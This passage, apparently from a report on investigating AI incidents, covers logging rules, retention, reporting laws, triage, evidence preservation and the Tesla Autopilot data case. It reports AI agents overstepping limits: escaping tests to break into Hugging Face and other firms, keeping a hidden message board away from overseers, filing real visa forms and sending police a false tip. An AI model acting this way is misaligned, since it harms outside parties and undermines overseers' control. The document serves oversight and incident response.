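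Article 12 mostly sets out what logs should achieve, not which fields they must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where logs must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. For other systems, a company could keep a log for six months without recording the full input.

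Until this summer, the duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and moved that date to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The stated reason was that the technical standards and the bodies meant to check compliance were not ready, according to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

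The financial assistant might not be subject to these duties even then. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance, but not investment advice. EU rules on investment services separately require firms to keep records of client orders and related communications for five years, but those rules predate AI agents and do not mention a model's inputs.

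In the United States, NIST, NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance in October 2026, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The fifth of its ten practices is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs and for reconstructing what the agents did.

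The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break its operator's limits. An action caused by a prompt injection counts as instructed, because an attacker directed it. Without the agent's full input, it is hard for an investigator to tell whether an action was instructed. More detailed federal guidance may follow. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for further work.

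### The case against long retention

Cost is often the first objection to keeping full records, but for text it is a weak one. Suppose a firm makes 10,000 agent runs a day and keeps the records for six months, or 183 days. Each run begins with 4,000 tokens of input and has 50 steps, each of which adds 800 tokens. At about four bytes a token, the complete text of a run takes up

$$(4{,}000 + 50 \times 800) \times 4 = 176{,}000 \text{ bytes}.$$

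Adding 1,000 bytes a step for timestamps, settings and identifiers brings this to 226,000 bytes. Six months of records then come to about 414 gigabytes, which would cost roughly $8 a month to store at a typical cloud price of 2 cents per gigabyte. A provider with a billion such runs a day would need about 41 petabytes and pay around $830,000 a month.

Saving every step's input in full would take about 21 times as much space, because most of each input repeats the previous one. File snapshots can cost far more to store than text. At 200 megabytes a run, they would add 366 terabytes to the smaller firm's records and cost about $7,300 a month. A firm might reasonably save only the files that changed, or keep snapshots for less time than text.

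Privacy is a much stronger objection. A crash recorder stores a few seconds of speed and braking, but a financial assistant's transcripts may describe a client's debts, illness or divorce. They can also contain passwords and account numbers, so a large archive attracts thieves. EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, and a possible future investigation is a vague purpose.

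OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers zero-retention agreements, under which the provider keeps no records. Ezell and colleagues concede that a full investigation may then be impossible. Customers can still keep their own records, as Darinor recommends, but providers often withhold a model's raw chain of thought from customers, so under zero retention there may be no copy of it.

Companies also have a legal reason to keep fewer records. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. In US federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence generally begins only when a company should expect a lawsuit, so a company that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days, before anyone has complained, will usually face no penalty.

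A court can override such a policy once a lawsuit has begun. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days, but did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises. It stored the data separately and allowed only a small legal and security team to access it. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

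Sealed storage is one answer to the privacy objection. The company encrypts each record and splits the key with an independent body, so that neither can open the record alone, and a log records every opening. This reduces the risk from thieves and curious employees, but the OpenAI case suggests that a court could still order the parties to open the records. Cockpit voice recordings have stronger protection because US law bars accident investigators from publishing them and restricts their use in lawsuits. Sealed AI records would need a similar law to protect them from uses unrelated to the incident.

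A company can also keep some parts of a record longer than others. It can put only hashes in the chain and store the text elsewhere, which lets it delete a client's conversation without breaking the chain. If the client has kept an exact copy, the hash can prove that the copy is genuine. The company should add a random value to each text before hashing it, because otherwise someone could identify a short message by hashing likely guesses.

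Ezell and colleagues favour keeping records for a limited period by default, and for longer when something calls for investigation. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage rules. A crash recorder works similarly, but a car detects a collision at once, while harm from an AI system may take months to come to light. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and Hoefer notes that the company did not detect it until late September. Under a strict 30-day limit, the record of that run would have been deleted before anyone knew to save it.

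Ezell and colleagues would therefore let developers keep logs longer from the outset where an incident is more likely or could do more damage, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can spend a user's money. Six months of records would have covered the police tip, but they might not be enough for a client who discovers only at the end of the tax year that a recommended product was fraudulent.

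## Finding out about incidents and deciding which to investigate

Records help an investigator only if someone learns that an incident has happened. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, says the public learned of this year's best-known AI incidents from independent researchers, government testers, companies that AI agents had broken into, and the AI developers themselves. Some reporting laws were already in force, but these incidents did not become public through them.

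### What companies have to report

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that one of its agents has escaped the environment meant to contain it (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). The main reporting duties come from the EU and three US states, and the states' laws cover only "frontier" models, roughly the most capable ones. In October the White House added its own demands.

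| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Must an investigation follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (from December 2027 for most systems) | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | National market surveillance authority | Yes, by the provider itself |
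| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incidents", defined as above | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office | No independent one |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | No |
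| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state office | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | State authorities | No |
| White House statement, October 2026 | All AI companies | "Incidents involving their models", with no definition | Immediately | Federal officials, those affected and the public | Not specified, but companies must repair the harm |

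California sets a high threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Deception counts only if it materially increases such a risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

The White House's demands are much broader, but little exists yet to enforce them. The statement from its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, called notification "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) note in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement named no penalty. A few days later, Hoefer writes, the task force assigned the defence official Emil Michael to design a reporting process.

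The financial assistant's case would probably fall outside all the laws in the table, because the assistant is not a high-risk system under the EU's Act and nobody was injured. But the model's provider might have a duty under Article 55 if the AI Office treated the clients' losses as serious harm to property.

### Incidents that fell through

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach, because it caused none of the harms listed in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but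 it is not binding. They also think no escape so far has clearly met the American states' definition.

Companies have therefore mostly chosen when to disclose incidents. After an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI waited a month before writing to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

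Anthropic's disclosures in October 2026 came after a longer delay, because the company was unaware of the incidents for most of that time. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. The model filed one visa application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered them in late September and told the department on 8 October. The department had not processed any of them.

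The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). On a page about an unsolved murder, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. The police had the tip in their records from 18 July, marked as spam, but did not know what it was until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

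Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. Legal deadlines generally start when a company learns of an incident. If the tip had qualified under California's law, giving notice nine or ten days after discovery would have met the deadline, although the police called the overall delay "unacceptable". New York's 72-hour limit would have shortened the time between discovery and notice, but not the 72 days before discovery.

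A company has to search for such cases, which is hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three cases of Claude models breaking into outside systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, which Anthropic noticed only while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then ran an automated scan of 481 million transcripts, which flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. People would have needed about 153,000 hours to review them at a minute each. The wider scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The police tip and the visa applications, which Anthropic considers much less severe, came to light later that month.

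Company filings are also an unreliable source for finding incidents. A 2026 study found that only 4 of 307 documented AI incidents were specifically identifiable in them.

### Proposals for a better system

GovAI recommends seven changes to the American and European rules:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
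3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution, so that people can tell which agent acted.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, meaning legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

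The first two would bring the visa applications and the police tip within the rules. The fourth matters for recipients, since the police could hardly report an AI incident when all they had was an anonymous message in a spam folder.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. They describe seven choices in designing a system: its goal, who sends and receives reports, whether it covers safety, security or rights, how close to harm an event must come to be reported, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report. The goal shapes most of the other choices. For example, a system meant for learning needs people to admit mistakes, and they will admit fewer if reports lead to fines.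 Few systems achieve both learning and accountability, so Wei and Heim suggest that a government wanting both may need more than one system.

The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, gave its voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System to NASA, which has no regulatory power over them. NASA can guarantee reporters anonymity and offer them some protection from liability. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may have a reason not to invite reports if many incidents would make it look bad.

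### Near misses, internal tests and reports from the public

Near misses are worth reporting because luck often determines whether the same behaviour does harm. A spam filter stopped the false tip, but on another site a tip with the same cause might have reached a detective and cast suspicion on a real person. Near misses are also more common than disasters, so investigators can find patterns in them sooner. The voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA already includes channels for sharing them.

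The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, disagrees with making this compulsory. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that broad definitions produce so many reports that officials miss the important ones, and that vague definitions lead companies to report different things. The Forum prefers that companies share near misses voluntarily, and warns that they will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty.

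Its members would bear the burden of a wider duty to report, but NASA's voluntary system for aviation gives the argument some support. But individual pilots and controllers report to that system, so an event can become known even if the airline doesn't disclose it. Google's two-month delay suggests that voluntary disclosure by AI companies has a weaker record. A compulsory rule with a narrow definition seems better. It would require a company to report any action by its model that reached a person or system outside the intended limits, whether or not the action did damage.

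That definition would also solve most of the problem with internal testing. Testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, so a duty to report every instance would send regulators too many reports of successful tests and might discourage difficult ones. But the Hugging Face breach, the visa applications and the police tip all came from tests that affected outsiders, and a rule limited to released products would have missed all three. The federal guidance goes further and counts a serious breach of an agent's controls even if nobody outside the company is affected. This would catch more warning signs, though it relies on companies to judge what is serious.

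The Forum also wants deadlines that allow time for proper analysis, whereas OpenAI's apology to Australia concerned the problems caused by waiting for it. A two-stage report would address both concerns, and Article 73 allows an incomplete first notice followed by a full account.

Members of the public can report incidents that a developer cannot see. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) call for reports from the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy agents, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. They also object to laws that select models by the computing power used to train them, because smaller models can do damage too. In June, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated a computer worm that ran on publicly available models and adapted as it spread.

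Accepting reports from more sources brings in more incidents and more detail about them. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. California's law already lets the public report critical safety incidents. However, these extra reports can be of lower quality. A client of the financial assistant could report a loss and a conversation, but would seldom know whether the model, the firm's documents or an attacker was responsible. Investigators should treat such a report as a reason to request the logs, and expect many of these reports to yield nothing useful.

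### A triage rule

Any of these extensions would produce more reports than investigators could examine. The following rule is one way to choose. An examiner gives each incident 0 to 3 points on each of three questions:

- **Severity:** 0 for no effect on outsiders, 1 for a minor effect, 2 for serious harm to a few people or organisations, 3 for a death or serious harm to many. A near miss scores one point less than the harm it could easily have caused.
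- **Novelty:** 0 if the cause and the fix are well known, 3 if nobody can explain the behaviour.
- **Recurrence:** 0 if the system is gone and nothing similar is in use, 3 if the behaviour is frequent or the system is widespread and unchanged.

Incidents with a total score below 4 go into a database. Those scoring 4 or more get at least a short inquiry. The highest-scoring incidents get a full investigation, and so does any incident involving a death, whatever its score.

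The examiner then asks for evidence to be preserved in every case that scores 4 or more, starting with the cases whose evidence is about to disappear. A case's score does not drop when the surviving evidence is unlikely to answer the question, because lowering it would reward a company for deleting its logs. If important records have already gone, the inquiry covers the questions that the remaining evidence can answer and why the records are missing.

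The financial assistant and the police tip are useful to compare with a test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the test, in which AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

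| Incident | Severity | Novelty | Recurrence | Total | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Transcript survives |
| AISI test runs | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | Transcripts survive |
| Financial assistant | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Provider has replaced the model; logs may expire |

The tip scores low on novelty because Anthropic has a plausible explanation, which is that the model was producing example content and its instructions did not forbid forms. It scores 2 for recurrence because other agents fill in forms every day. The AISI runs score highest because the model overstepped in about a fifth of them. An examiner should still begin with the financial assistant, because the firm's logs may be gone by next month, while AISI's transcripts will still be available. Another examiner could reasonably move any of these scores by a point, which would matter most for the financial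 assistant.

The workload depends mainly on the score at which a full investigation begins. The OECD's mostly automated tracker was adding about 330 incident reports a month in 2025, or about 3,960 a year, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The assumptions here are that sorting a report takes 1 hour, a short inquiry 40 hours and a full investigation 1,000 hours, and that an investigator works 1,600 hours a year. A further assumption is that 20% of reports score at least 4, 5% at least 6 and 1% at least 8.

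| Full investigation from | Which of the three qualify | Full investigations a year | Total hours | Investigators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | AISI runs | 40 | 74,000 | 46 |
| 6 points | AISI runs, financial assistant | 198 | 226,000 | 141 |
| 4 points | All three | 792 | 796,000 | 497 |

The hours and percentages are guesses, and a new office should replace them with its own figures after a year. But sorting takes little staff time under almost any plausible figures. Here it takes 3,960 hours, or the time of two and a half investigators. The Frontier Model Forum's worry about volume is therefore a better argument against investigating every near miss than against collecting reports of them.

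A threshold of 6 seems a sensible aim, and 8 a more realistic start for a small office. With either threshold, the office should pick a few low-scoring reports at random each year and give them a short inquiry. First accounts are often wrong, and without this check nobody would know how many serious cases had received low scores. Twenty of these inquiries would take 800 hours, half of one investigator's year.

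## Securing the evidence in the first hours and days

By the time an examiner has scored an incident, some of its evidence has usually gone. The person best placed to save the rest is often an engineer at the affected company, who is also trying to get the service working again. That engineer needs a short procedure to follow in order:

1. Fix the time. Note when the harm happened and in which time zone, and how far each system's clock is from a reference clock.
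2. Freeze deletion. Switch off every routine that deletes or overwrites records, and ask other companies that hold evidence to do the same.
3. Capture what disappears first, such as the memory of a running server.
4. Snapshot what changes, such as the retrieval store and the assistant's settings.
5. Hash and seal what is stable, such as the model's weights. Sealing means storing a copy where nobody can alter it.
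6. Log every transfer, including who gave what to whom, when, and with which hash.

Suspending deletion comes before any copying because it takes minutes and protects evidence nobody has yet thought to collect. The log of evidence transfers has to start with the first copy, even though most transfers happen later.

### What disappears first

Computer investigators have long collected the shortest-lived evidence first. RFC 3227, an internet guideline from 2002, ranks evidence from the contents of a processor and its memory, through disks, to archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a nine-layer order of volatility for AI systems. The ranking below is theirs, but the lifetimes are rough and depend on the system.

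| Layer | How long it lasts | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory: the model's intermediate calculations on the AI chips | Often less than one request | Whoever runs the chips, with recording tools already in place |
| 2. Assembled context: the exact text the model received | Until the request ends, unless software logs it | Firm or provider |
| 3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Moments | Firm or provider, if capture was already running |
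| 4. Server memory: the current state of the scaffolding and serving software | Until the software stops or the server restarts | Whoever runs the server |
| 5. Serving logs | Until the retention period ends, often 30 days | Firm and provider, each for its own logs |
| 6. Retrieval store | Until the next edit | Firm |
| 7. The agent's saved traces and memory | Months, if the scaffolding saves them, though the agent may keep changing its memory | Firm |
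| 8. Weights and checkpoints (versions saved during training) | Until the provider deletes them | Provider |
| 9. Training data and the record of how the developer made the model | Usually longest of all | Original developer |

An investigator who arrives the next morning will find nothing in the first three layers unless the company was already recording them. Even with preparation, investigators mostly cannot yet recover accelerator memory. Recovering server memory is more realistic, but few tools can interpret an AI framework's data in it.

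Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise collecting the most volatile evidence within reach first, even if more stable evidence would be more informative. They call their workflow a first scaffold, and nobody has tested it on a set of real investigations. A layer's rank may not match how soon its evidence could be lost. If staff edit the retrieval store every hour and the firm keeps its logs for six months, investigators should collect the store first, even though it ranks below the logs. They should therefore ask when each item will next change or expire, and use the nine layers as a checklist.

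The ranking also shows what Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the volatility-reachability inversion. The most durable evidence often explains an incident best, but it usually stays with the provider, where the party harmed first cannot get it. This is clearest when the fault lies in training. After a prompt injection, the most informative evidence may instead be the assembled context, which the firm can keep. But the client who lost money can get neither the context nor the weights, and may have only a chat history and a bank statement.

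### When stopping the harm destroys evidence

The quickest way to stop a misbehaving system is often to delete, restart or rebuild part of it. OpenAI's engineers did this a few days before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

From May 2026, agents in OpenAI's training runs and tests left notes for one another on Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages. Their activity overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders the next day found signs of an administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running early on 6 July.

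Accounts of what happened to the notes differ. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI, lists deleting the notes among the company's responses to the outage. OpenAI told three outside investigators that the switch to a fresh server had erased them. Both accounts are compatible with OpenAI's report if the notes disappeared from the live server but survived in the preserved storage. The report quotes a note from 12 May, so the company kept some record of them.

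The outside investigators did not get that record. They had one transcript from before the switch and no messages from the board between 26 June and 6 July, so they had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

OpenAI's incident response leaders did not recognise the significance of the notes at the time. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages on the rebuilt server. The attack on Hugging Face followed. Keeping the notes visible might have helped, but their removal was probably not the main failure. On 27 June, responders had already linked suspicious activity to an improvised message board, and on-call staff had advised that the test could continue.

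OpenAI handled another set of files better. After an alert on 19 July, it began a controlled process to preserve and then remove files that its agents had stored in an outside account. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach, and its investigators had seen the same outside account. If OpenAI had deleted the files without preserving them, the two companies might have taken longer to realise that they were investigating the same incident.

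Waiting can also damage evidence. By the time OpenAI copied the later message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the machines running it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board, but could not rule it out. Stopping the agents sooner would have protected outsiders and the records.

For most incidents, the following rule would settle whether containment comes first:

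1. If a step stops the harm and leaves the evidence intact, take it immediately. Examples are disabling a tool, revoking a credential or disconnecting a server from the network without switching it off.
2. If only a destructive step will work, copy the evidence first, provided that the copy will finish before further serious harm is likely.
3. If delay could cost a life or cause serious harm that nobody can undo, take the destructive step at once. Record what it destroyed and who decided.
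4. If nobody can tell which case applies within 30 minutes, treat the harm as serious and contain it.

The time limit comes from OpenAI's new procedure for its most severe alerts, under which staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Suppose the financial assistant triggers an unauthorised transaction every hour, at an average loss of $3,000, and copying the retrieval store takes 40 minutes. Waiting for the copy to finish before stopping the transactions would cost clients about $2,000 on average. Disabling the transaction tool takes a minute and leaves the store untouched, so the firm should do that first. It should also block clients from the assistant, which can still give bad advice without the tool.

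A company could abuse the third part of the rule by declaring an emergency and deleting embarrassing evidence. Requiring it to tell an outside authority promptly would make this harder, though the authority could do little about evidence that was already deleted.

### Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act

Article 73(6) (European Commission, *Article 73*) requires a provider that has reported a serious incident to investigate it without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

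The provider must notify the authority before changing the system, but it does not have to wait for permission, so it could make the change an hour later. The prohibition also concerns investigations, so it may not apply to an emergency patch or a routine update by a team that is not investigating. The law firm Latham & Watkins likewise describes the Commission's draft guidance as covering changes during the investigation. A deployer such as the advisory firm comes under Article 73 only if it cannot reach the provider, so the prohibition would not normally stop the firm from altering its own retrieval store.

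A stronger rule would require the provider to preserve a copy of the original system before changing it, which is usually possible with software. OpenAI eventually did something similar with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It shut the model down, encrypted it and moved the remaining copies to restricted storage. This prevented further use of the model while preserving its weights for examination.

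### Proving which model it was

Providers often update or retire a model without telling customers, and may route requests between models in ways customers cannot see. A later test, such as the regulator's test of the financial assistant, may therefore examine a different system from the one involved in the incident.

Model version attestation would address this, provided that it covers the retrieval state and serving conditions as well as the model's version and settings. Dehghantanha and Homayoun present it as an open problem and do not specify a mechanism, but one could work like this:

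1. Before releasing a version, the provider hashes its weights and configuration and deposits the hashes with an outside body.
2. With each response, the provider signs a statement containing those hashes, the time, the sampling settings, and hashes of the full input and the output.
3. The firm stores the statement in its own log, along with the input and output.
4. After an incident, an examiner confirms that the preserved weights match the deposited hash, and runs the original input through them.

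The signature proves only that the provider made the statement, so the rerun is essential. If the software adds numbers in the same order each time, as in Horace He's experiment, and the provider has recorded any random seed, the rerun should reproduce the original output exactly. Otherwise the examiner can only check whether the model was likely to produce that output.

The rerun requires the provider to keep the retired model's weights, which are cheap to store. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which costs about $40 a month to store at 2 cents per gigabyte. Running the model again costs more because it needs many AI chips and the old serving software. In November 2025, Anthropic promised that for as long as the company exists, it will keep the weights of every model it releases publicly. Even when the weights have been kept, investigators still need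 evidence of which version answered a particular request.

Without attestation, a regulator can still send the assistant each of a fixed set of prompts many times on the first day and save the answers with the reported version. Repeating the prompts later can reveal that the model has changed since that first test, but not whether it changed between the incident and the test.

### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

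On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour. Its driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had bent down to look for a phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Within about three minutes, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" containing video and sensor data. Once Tesla's server had acknowledged it, the car "unlinked" its own copy. Unlinking a file marks its space as free, but the data remain until something overwrites them. Tesla said for years that it did not have the snapshot.

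Thadani and Siddiqui recount in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a police investigator took the car's Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre about two months after the crash, where a technician told him the data were corrupted. Switching the computer on was risky because it could start a software update, which might overwrite data that had been unlinked but were still stored. The technician later swore that he had never switched it on, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence against it.

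The police kept the computer. In 2024, the plaintiffs' lawyers retrieved it and hired a hacker known online as greentheonly. Tesla proposed powering it on to see what it contained, but he objected and worked from a forensic copy instead. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion, along with Tesla's acknowledgement.

The plaintiffs' expert witness, the forensic engineer Alan Moore, explained the data to the jury. According to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), Moore found the snapshot's file name, hash and exact location on Tesla's server. The plaintiffs used these details to demand the server's logs, and Tesla then produced the file. The logs showed that the file had reached the server at 6:16 p.m. Pacific time, two minutes after the crash in Florida at 9:14 p.m. Eastern time. Anyone who overlooked the time zones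 would have thought it arrived almost three hours before the crash.

Electrek accuses Tesla of a cover-up. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" and argued that it had no reason to hide a recording that showed the driver had time to react. An engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the server copy from the central database, but Electrek reports that Tesla produced the original file untouched. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had intentionally failed to produce the data, but she made the company pay the cost of recovering them.

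In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The award was $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports the appeal, lists the case as pending in *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

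The plaintiffs succeeded because the police had held a physical copy for five years and someone outside Tesla knew how to read it. A client of a hosted AI assistant has no such copy, so if the provider and the firm both say that a record does not exist, the client may have no way to check.

### Legal holds and penalties

A legal hold is an instruction to a company's staff to stop deleting anything relevant to a current or expected lawsuit. After an AI incident, the hold needs to list the retrieval store, old system prompts and the exact model version, because a general instruction to keep "documents" might not reach the engineers who manage these items. An injured client can send the firm and the provider a letter asking them to preserve the same items, which makes it harder for either company to argue later that it did not expect a claim.

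Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic evidence it should have preserved because it failed to take reasonable steps, and the evidence cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to repair the damage, such as allowing that side to present evidence about the loss. The court can impose the most severe penalties only if it finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. It can then tell jurors to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party, dismiss the case or enter judgment against that party.

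Intent is hard to prove when a scheduled program deletes a log or a routine update replaces a model. Companies therefore risk less by letting automatic deletion run than by deleting a file by hand, even though the evidence is lost either way. The same problem arises in criminal cases, where prosecutors must prove that someone destroyed records with the intent to obstruct a federal investigation, a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison.

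Courts can also punish a party for withholding evidence that still exists. In another Florida case, a family has asked a state court for case-ending sanctions because Tesla allegedly refused to hand over records of impact tests, according to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*.

### A custody log for the financial assistant

In the financial assistant's case, the firm, the model's provider and the bank all hold evidence, and the firm cannot order the other two to preserve theirs. A contract clause requiring the provider to preserve evidence would help, since a lawsuit against the firm alone does not automatically oblige the provider to do so.

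Each company should log its own evidence, and both sides should record every transfer. The recipient recomputes the hash and checks it against the sender's. Hashes also let a company keep evidence secret and still prove later that it hasn't changed. If the provider gives the firm a hash of the weights now, it can later prove that the copy it shows a court is the one it preserved.

Suppose the unauthorised transaction took place at 14:07 UTC on 2 March and the client complained the next morning. The combined log might look like this, with invented details and shortened hashes. A real log would name each person.

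| Time (UTC) | Who | Action | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:25 | Firm's engineer | Checked clocks: firm's 0.4 seconds fast, bank's 2 seconds slow | – |
| 09:27 | Firm's engineer | Disabled the transaction tool and blocked clients' access; left servers running | – |
| 09:31 | Firm's engineer | Suspended deletion; sent preservation requests to provider and bank | – |
| 09:50 | Firm's engineer | Copied server memory to sealed storage | 4c1e |
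| 10:20 | Firm's engineer | Copied logs, prompts and tool-call records since 1 February | a97b |
| 11:05 | Firm's engineer | Copied the retrieval store and its edit history | 03fd |
| 4 March, 16:40 | Provider's security lead | Copied weights, fine-tuning data and configuration; gave the firm only the hash | e2d8 |
| 5 March, 10:00 | Firm to outside examiner | Transferred the logs; examiner's hash did not match | 5b60 |
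| 10:45 | Firm to outside examiner | Repeated the transfer; hashes matched | a97b |
| 9 March, 08:00 | Provider | Released a new version under the same model name | – |
| 12 March, 14:00 | Regulator's examiner | Received the firm's transcripts; hashes matched | 6e24 |
| 15:30 | Regulator's examiner | Ran 200 test prompts; saved outputs and the reported version | 71aa |

The failed transfer on 5 March has to stay in the log. In this example, the transfer software changed the characters that mark the ends of lines, which altered the hash but not the text. An opposing lawyer who found the mismatch later, without that explanation, could suggest that someone had edited the logs.

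The log also shows where custody is weakest. Nobody suspended deletion until more than 19 hours after the transaction, and the firm didn't copy the retrieval store until almost 21 hours after. If someone had corrupted an entry and restored it before then, only the edit history could show this. The provider copied its weights just over two days after the transaction. The hash shows whether anyone has changed that copy since, but not whether those weights produced the harmful output. The regulator ran its test three days after the update, so the 200 outputs are evidence about the new version.

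## Reconstructing the sequence of events

Once investigators have secured the evidence, they can start to put it in order. The records come from different machines belonging to different companies, so investigators have to correct for differences between their clocks, link each action to the run that produced it, compare independent sources, and estimate how much is missing. Missing records are easy to overlook because a timeline with gaps can look complete.

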